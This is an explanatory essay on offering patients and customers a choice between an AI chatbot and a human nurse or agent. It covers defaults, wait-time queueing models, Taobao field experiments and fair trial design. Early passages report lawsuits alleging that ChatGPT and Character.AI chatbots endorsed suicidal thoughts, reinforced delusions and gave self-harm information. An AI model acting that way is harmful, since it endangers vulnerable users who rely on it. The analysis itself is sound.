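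This is a company's argument, not a court's finding. It is related to the legal defence known as assumption of risk, under which people who knowingly accept a danger can't recover for the harm it causes. The argument fits Scanlon's account badly, because a rule in the terms of use is like a warning sign without a fence, and people who are thinking about suicide are unlikely to have studied it. The Forfeiture View doesn't help OpenAI much either, unless a 16-year-old in despair can knowingly give up this kind of complaint.

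An earlier case might have clarified who is responsible, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The companies argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that the judge was not persuaded and refused to dismiss the case.

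Many similar claims are pending. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court grouped 12 of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on harming themselves. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 more complaints filed on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general.

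The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. If they can prove the accusation, it would weaken any argument that users accepted the risk, because people can't knowingly accept a danger when the company has told them the product is safe. An insurer that advertised its chatbot as "reliable medical advice in seconds" would have the same difficulty arguing that the man with the clot accepted the risk.

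### Who people blame

Only people who complain reach a court, and someone who chose the AI himself may be less likely to complain. The man in hospital may see himself as the cause of the harm, like the students who had to decide for a sick baby in the experiments on parents' choices. He may think more about his decision not to wait for the nurse than about the chatbot's mistake.

Other people may also judge a harm differently if the victim could have avoided it. Voorhoeve cites studies in which respondents gave priority to reducing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well. The respondents were still generally willing to spend a lot to prevent avoidable harms, so they didn't think having a choice removes the victim's claim to protection.

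Those studies asked about priorities for preventing harm, and the experiments on parents involved a tragic decision but no bad advice. A closer test would give the same bad advice to people who had chosen an AI and people who had been given one, then ask both groups how much they blamed themselves and the provider. If those who chose blamed themselves more, the insurer would receive fewer complaints and might take longer to learn that its chatbot misses blood clots.

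### Leaving users to protect themselves

Privacy rules often rely on notice and choice. A company tells people what it wants to do with their data, and they agree or refuse. A familiar example is the cookie banner, which asks visitors to accept or reject tracking. Critics object that this leaves users to protect their own privacy. The company writes the question, designs the buttons and knows what happens to the data, while the user came for something else, such as a recipe, and clicks whatever closes the banner.

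European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaigning organisation, sees the same problem in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, its policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the proposal's bans on manipulative design but criticises its approach to addictive features such as autoplay, which would largely be to make companies provide an off switch. The European Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet 58% of respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in.

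Domínguez de Olazábal warns that an off switch should never become "a convenient defense for manipulation". A "Talk to a person" button could become one too. An insurer could employ too few nurses, show patients the resulting two-hour wait, and then say that anyone harmed by the chatbot had been free to choose a nurse. The user is under more pressure here than with a cookie banner, because rejecting the AI means waiting two hours, while rejecting cookies usually takes a few clicks.

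She also argues that people become vulnerable through their situation, for example when they are exhausted, lonely or short of money. The proposed law seems to reflect part of this view. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the law recognises vulnerability arising from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age or disability. A healthy adult who is normally good at looking after himself may be much worse at it when he has just taken a long flight and his leg hurts.

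### Would it be better to remove the choice?

If choosing leaves people exposed to harm, a regulator could forbid the insurer to offer AI advice on symptoms and have everyone wait for a nurse. One objection is that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's decisions for their own good. Scanlon thinks such restrictions are likely to seem justified when the possible loss is very serious, when people would have trouble avoiding it through their own choices, when choosing means little to them, and when most people would be prone to the same mistake, so that the restriction doesn't treat one group as inferior.

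A ban on AI advice about symptoms meets some of these tests. A missed blood clot can kill, and patients can't judge the chatbot's accuracy. But the choice may matter a lot to someone who is too ashamed of a symptom to tell a nurse but would tell a machine. It is also unclear whether choosing the AI is a mistake for most people, since that depends on how good the AI is and what they would do without it.

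Removing the AI could leave some people with no help at all. Suppose 1,000 patients contact the service in a month and 50 of them have a dangerous condition. If the only option is a nurse who answers in two hours, 30% give up before she does, including 15 of the 50. If everyone uses the AI instead, it misses 10% of the dangerous cases, or 5 people. Removing the AI would then leave 10 more people in danger. If the AI missed 40%, or 20 people, removing it would leave 5 fewer in danger.

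This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the nurse never makes a mistake and that patients who give up waiting don't find help elsewhere. Under those assumptions, the AI makes patients safer whenever the share of dangerous cases it misses is smaller than the share of patients who would give up waiting.

That is a reason to keep the AI button, but the insurer is still responsible when the chatbot gives wrong advice. If a simple question about swelling would have caught the five cases the AI misses, the insurer can't reasonably tell those patients that the service did more good than harm overall.

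This liability could force providers to withdraw a useful service, particularly small organisations that can't afford a large claim. But a provider can instead limit what its chatbot does. An insurer that isn't willing to take responsibility for AI advice about a swollen leg can have the chatbot send those patients straight to the nurse and keep answering questions about prescriptions and appointments.

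## How should the choice be offered, and what does it take to honour it?

A health insurer that adds the buttons "Chat with AI" and "Talk to a nurse" to its advice chat has to decide who sees them, which helper answers if a patient picks neither, and what to tell patients about the wait. It also needs enough nurses for the patients who want one. Any of these decisions can push people towards the cheaper helper while the choice on screen still looks fair.

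### Whom to ask

Asking everyone to choose is simple, but it wastes time when only one helper can do the job. If the chatbot has no authority to approve a claim, a patient who picks it to get one approved will talk to it for a few minutes and then have to queue for a person. The insurer should send that patient straight to a person and say why. Someone who seems to be in immediate danger shouldn't be offered a neutral choice either.

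The share of requests that an AI can handle varies between services. Alibaba tested an AI system in customer service for its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, and classed fewer than 10% of chats as standard enough for the AI to handle (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Current systems can probably handle many more. A service can often tell what someone needs from the page they are on, or from one short menu before the two buttons.

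Selective asking is also easy to abuse. A company can hide the button for reaching a person whenever the queue is long, or show it only to customers who spend a lot, and still truthfully say that it offers a choice. This would be harder to hide if the company had to publish its rule for when to offer the choice and the share of users who saw both buttons.

### The default and the wording

People tend to stay with an option that someone has already selected for them. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* gives two well-known examples. Fewer people become organ donors when they have to opt in than when they have to opt out, and more employees have a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically.

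The usual size of such effects is less clear. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes an analysis that covered more than 200 studies and concluded that nudges work. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrects that analysis for journals' tendency to publish positive results and finds no evidence of an overall effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) interprets the same data as showing that effects vary too much to count on.

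These analyses combine many kinds of nudge, so they don't show how strong a default would be in a chat window. A default there can matter even if it changes nobody's mind. In SiteGPT's version, for example, visitors who start typing get the AI, even if they never noticed the buttons. The insurer could avoid this by disabling the text box until the patient chooses the AI or a person, but that adds a click for everyone and requires a fallback for people who can't decide.

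Wording can favour one helper too. "Get an answer now" and "Join the queue" may both be accurate, but they don't sound equally attractive. If the option is worded "Skip the AI assistant", users who want a nurse have to refuse the AI rather than ask for the nurse. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) notes that people's preferences can depend on whether they are asked to choose an option or reject one, and that researchers have rarely tested several nudges together.

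The insurer can test how much the screen's layout affects patients' choices by swapping the default and the order of the buttons for a random half of patients. If 40% choose a nurse with one layout and 60% with the other, neither figure is a reliable measure of what patients want.

### What to say about the wait and the AI's ability

Patients need to know how long each helper takes and how often the AI resolves problems like theirs. The screen should also show what happens if the AI fails: "The AI usually takes 2 minutes and settles 7 in 10 questions like this. If it can't, you keep your place in the queue for a nurse." The figures should be recent and specific to the type of problem, because a chatbot that is good at handling prescriptions may be poor at assessing symptoms.

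Information about a queue can make people leave it. *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (Koole and Mandelbaum, 2002) describes a call centre that told waiting callers their position in the queue. Callers hung up noticeably more often just after each announcement, although the announcements were presumably meant to reassure them. Some may have been right to leave, if they learned that the wait was longer than they had time for, but they would have lost less time if they had known before they joined.

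A company can mislead people about this choice without showing them a false number. It can give the AI's average time beside the longest likely wait for an employee, as in "about 2 minutes" and "up to 40 minutes". It can also count a chat as solved whenever the customer stops typing. The company should give the same kind of estimate for both options. A better test of success is whether the customer had to come back about the same problem.

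### When to offer the choice again

People who chose the AI need another chance to choose, and the Taobao experiment suggests it should come early. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024, including two weeks before the AI system started. Alibaba randomly gave some workers the system, which answered standard chats while the workers supervised it and took over when necessary. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

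Chats became shorter on average, and the share of customers who came back with the same issue changed little. But customers gave much lower ratings to the standard chats when the AI system handled them. How well a human takeover worked depended on what had prompted it:

| What prompted the takeover | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the AI couldn't solve | The worker preserved the quality of service |
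| Software detected that the customer was frustrated | The worker was less able to repair the conversation |
| The supervising worker decided to step in | Quality fell less when the worker stepped in before frustration set in |

Workers also put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, sending fewer messages and doing less to seek information and offer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since the customer was already upset when the worker arrived. That is plausible, but Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI system, not when they took over, so the frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but paid for the standard chats by number.

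A button for reaching a person should stay visible throughout the conversation. The AI should mention it after its first failed answer, because if it waits for signs of anger, the employee who takes over will start with an angry customer.

Repeat offers can also wear people down. A company can offer the AI every two minutes to everyone waiting for a person, but never offer a person to those using the AI. Someone who has refused the AI once should not have to refuse it again unless something relevant has changed, such as the wait getting much longer.

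### What passes across at a handoff

*Customer Service Operations* reports a survey in which customers preferred warm transfers, where the first helper passes on what they have learned, even if this meant a longer wait. Chatbots at the time typically couldn't do this. Current language models can easily summarise a conversation, so if customers still have to start again after talking to a chatbot, it is mostly because of how the company connected its systems.

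A useful summary includes the problem, what the AI has told the user and tried, and any deadline. For a woman disputing a charge, the date of the bill matters more than a full transcript. She should be able to read and correct the summary, because an employee who starts from the AI's misunderstanding may repeat it.

She should also know before she starts that an employee may read the conversation. Some people choose the AI so that nobody will judge them, and they may want to pass on the problem without everything they said about it. The simplest solution is to let them edit the summary before the employee receives it.

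A bad handoff can also discourage people from asking for a person. If everyone who asks has to fill in a form and explain the problem again, fewer will ask next time, and the company can present the drop in requests as growing satisfaction with its AI.

### Seven nurses and a hundred patients

A screen that offers the choice fairly is useless if no nurse is free to answer. Suppose the insurer's chat gets 100 contacts an hour and seven nurses are on duty. If each patient takes 6 minutes, a nurse can help 10 an hour, so the seven can help 70.

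The standard way to estimate the wait is a model called Erlang C, which call centres use more than any other to plan staffing, according to Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*. It assumes that people arrive at random and that nobody gives up. It also assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most conversations are short and a few are very long. The formula is:

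Average wait = C / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of nurses, μ is the number of patients each can help in an hour, λ is the number who ask for a nurse in an hour, and C is the probability that a new patient finds every nurse busy. The bottom of the fraction is the spare capacity. To find C, let a = λ/μ, the average number of nurses the work requires. Then:

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

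If 60% of patients choose a nurse, a is 6, X is 388.8 and the other terms add up to 244.6, so C is 0.614. The spare capacity is 10 patients an hour, so the average wait is 0.614/10 of an hour, or 3.7 minutes. If 65% choose a nurse, C rises to 0.795 and the spare capacity halves to 5, so the average wait is 0.795/5 of an hour, or 9.5 minutes.

At 70%, seven nurses have no spare capacity. They could keep up only if a patient arrived just as each nurse became free. In practice arrivals are uneven, so nurses are sometimes idle for a few minutes. They can never make up that time, so the queue keeps growing.

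| Patients who choose a nurse | Average wait if nobody gives up | Patients who give up if their average patience is 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 minute | 5% |
| 60% | 3.7 minutes | 10% |
| 65% | 9.5 minutes | 12% |
| 68% | 27.5 minutes | 14% |
| 70% | Grows without limit | 15% |

The last column comes from a related model, Erlang A, which includes people who give up waiting. Their leaving keeps the queue from growing forever. At 70%, about one in seven people leaves without help, but the average time in the queue is less than a minute, so a manager who looked only at that average would think the service was doing well.

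A new button colour, a bad news story or a winter flu outbreak might easily shift the share of people who choose a nurse by five or ten percentage points. Handoffs from the chatbot also add to the nurses' workload. If 60% choose a nurse at the start and the chatbot hands over a quarter of the other 40%, the nurses again have 70 patients an hour. An insurer that plans only for the people who choose a nurse at the start will have too few nurses.

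Small services are most at risk of long waits, because large teams handle random peaks in demand better. A service with ten times as many patients and nurses would have an average wait of only about half a minute at 65%, though it too would fail at 70%. For the small insurer, adding an eighth nurse would cut the wait from 9.5 minutes to 1.9.

### Who loses under each remedy

If the insurer can't hire another nurse, it can offer callbacks. These move work from a busy hour to a quieter one, but they don't add capacity. If 70 patients ask for a nurse every hour of the day, the list of callbacks grows just as the queue did. Some patients may also be unable to answer when the nurse rings, such as one who works on a noisy factory floor or shares a phone with the relative she wants to talk about.

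Appointments, which California's AB 1609 allows, have the same drawback for people who can't take a call at work, and they don't help anyone with an urgent problem. Missed appointments also waste nurses' time, unless a nurse can take someone from the queue instead.

Priority for urgent cases helps a few people a lot at little cost to the rest, provided that they really are few. Suppose 65 patients an hour ask for a nurse and the insurer puts some of them first:

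| Share of patients with priority | Average wait with priority | Average wait without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 9.5 minutes |
| 10% | 45 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
| 50% | 1.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |

If 10% of patients had priority, the man with the swollen calf would reach a nurse in under a minute, and most other patients would wait one minute longer. But somebody has to decide who is urgent, and patients who play down their symptoms would end up at the back of the queue. Kagan and colleagues' model supports giving priority to people whom the chatbot has failed. But if those people make up half the queue, patients who asked for a nurse at the start wait nearly twice as long, and some will learn to pick the AI just to get ahead.

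### What the human option contains when staff use AI

AI can also help the nurses work faster. If it cut each conversation from 6 minutes to 5, seven nurses could help 84 patients an hour, and the average wait at 70 requests an hour would be 2.4 minutes.

The best evidence on chat staff suggests smaller time savings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 new Taobao agents in early 2024. About half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which only the agents could see. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% on average. If the nurses' conversations became 1.1% shorter, patients would still wait over an hour at 70 requests an hour. But Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, so the length of a chat is only a rough guide to their workload.

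Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points out of 5, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. For the 20% of agents who had the best ratings beforehand, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These agents spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked.

Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long randomised field experiment with 138 customer service agents at a subscription company, covering more than 250,000 chats. The company gave agents access to AI-written suggestions on different dates, in random order, so the researchers could compare agents who had access with those still waiting. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the suggestions replied 22% faster, and the predicted cut in reply time for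 a brand-new agent was about 70%. They also sent more messages, and those messages contained more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest rise in empathy.

The customers' own messages became more positive too. By the end of a chat, their sentiment score was 0.451 points higher with AI assistance, on a scale with a maximum of 2, according to the experiment's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. Better sentiment doesn't necessarily mean that the problem was solved, however. People who complained repeatedly, for example about failed deliveries, were hardly any happier, because the suggestions couldn't fix the deliveries. The effect was larger for customers who wanted to cancel. One had dietary reasons for leaving, and the AI prompted the agent to offer a low-fat plan instead. That may have been good advice, but it also benefited the company by keeping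 a paying customer.

The data are from 2020 and 2021, and current AI models write much better suggestions, which makes it easier for an employee to approve a reply without thinking. Meincke and Terwiesch class a service as fully automated if the chatbot writes the replies, even when an employee checks each one before it goes out. It is sensible not to label such a service "person" on a button. An employee who uses AI to look something up or prepare a draft is still the helper, as long as they read the user's messages, decide what to say and can depart from the suggestion.

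The service should tell users about this help in one line under the button: "A nurse reads your messages and decides what to tell you. She may use AI to help write her replies." The main objection is that the label penalty could make good replies seem less caring. But people who choose a person rely on what that word means, and some would choose differently if they knew about the AI. In emotional support, people often want somebody's own effort, so a service should also offer replies written without AI if its staff can keep that promise.

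Telling users who is answering may also help after a chatbot has failed them, when they may mistake a fast human reply for another bot's. In the appendices to their experiment, Zhang and Narayandas propose either delaying the AI's suggestions or explaining that AI only assists the employee. A delay makes people wait longer so that they'll think a human is answering. An explanation is quicker and more honest, though the experiment didn't test it.

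### Measuring whether the choice is real

A provider can offer two buttons, present the choice fairly and have a short average wait while many people who want a person never reach one. To find out whether this is happening, it needs to track everyone who asked for a person, whether they pressed a button, typed a request or rang after hours.

| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
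|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | The share of people who asked for a person and spoke to one who could deal with the matter | It leaves out requests that the chatbot ignored or talked people out of |
| Wait | The time from the request to a person's first real reply, including the slowest tenth | It counts an automatic greeting as a reply or a callback as no wait |
| Abandonment | The share who left before a person answered | It looks low when people are too desperate to leave |
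| Resolution by channel | The share who didn't need to ask again, through any channel, within a week | People who gave up count as solved |
| Vulnerable groups | All of the above by age, disability, language and type of problem | A good overall average hides a small group that rarely gets through |

If a provider can publish only one figure, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn recommend the abandonment rate, because people who leave are saying that the service isn't worth the wait. They also show a flaw in targets based only on the waits of people who got through. The best way to meet such a target is to answer the newest caller first, because those who have waited longest will eventually hang up and won't be counted in the average.

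Satisfaction scores are a weak check on any of this, because users rated only about 15–17% of chats in the two Taobao experiments. The provider should also contact some of the people who left, since they know most about why the choice failed.

### A fair comparison

It is tempting to judge the two helpers by comparing the users who picked each one. This misleads because people with different problems pick different helpers. Suppose 600 users have an easy problem and 400 have a hard one:

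| | Chose the AI | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard problems solved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| All problems solved | 490 of 600 (82%) | 305 of 400 (76%) |

The person does better on easy problems and much better on hard ones, but the AI has the higher total because most of its users had easy problems. A company that saw only the last row might drop the better helper. Adjusting for the type of problem would fix this example, but users also differ in patience, confidence and distress, which a company can't fully record. Ni and colleagues faced the same difficulty with staff, because agents with lower ratings used the AI suggestions more. Simply comparing chats with and without AI could have made the suggestions look harmful.

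Random assignment solves the problem. To test the choice itself, the insurer could adapt the doubly randomised design from psychotherapy research and divide patients into three groups:

1. Patients in the first group see both buttons and get the helper they choose.
2. Patients in the second group start with the AI.
3. Patients in the third group go straight to the queue for a nurse.

Everyone can switch later, and anyone who seems to be in danger goes to a nurse immediately. Patients moved for safety still count in their original group's results. Patients who close the window do too, because leaving them out would hide the people a helper drove away.

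Suppose the AI-first group gets 60% of its problems solved and the nurse group 80%. If 60% of patients given a choice picked a nurse, then assigning helpers at random in the same proportions would solve 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60%, or 72%. If the group with a choice reaches 78%, the extra 6 points come from letting patients choose. If it reaches only 72%, offering the choice did not help solve more problems, though patients might still value it or drop out less.

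The groups must not share a queue, because a rush of patients who chose a nurse would delay the patients assigned to one and make the nurses look worse than they are. The insurer could run one arrangement each day, in random order, with the same seven nurses. This would also show whether it can still honour the choice on a busy Monday.

The insurer needs about 1,200 patients in each of two groups to detect a rise in resolution from 72% to 77% if it randomises patients individually, and more if it randomises whole days. At 100 contacts an hour, it can reach that number quickly. But it would need about 24,000 patients in each group to detect the same rise among patients who make up 5% of the total, such as those who need an interpreter. A trial that stops as soon as the overall result is clear will therefore provide little evidence about the people most likely to need a nurse.
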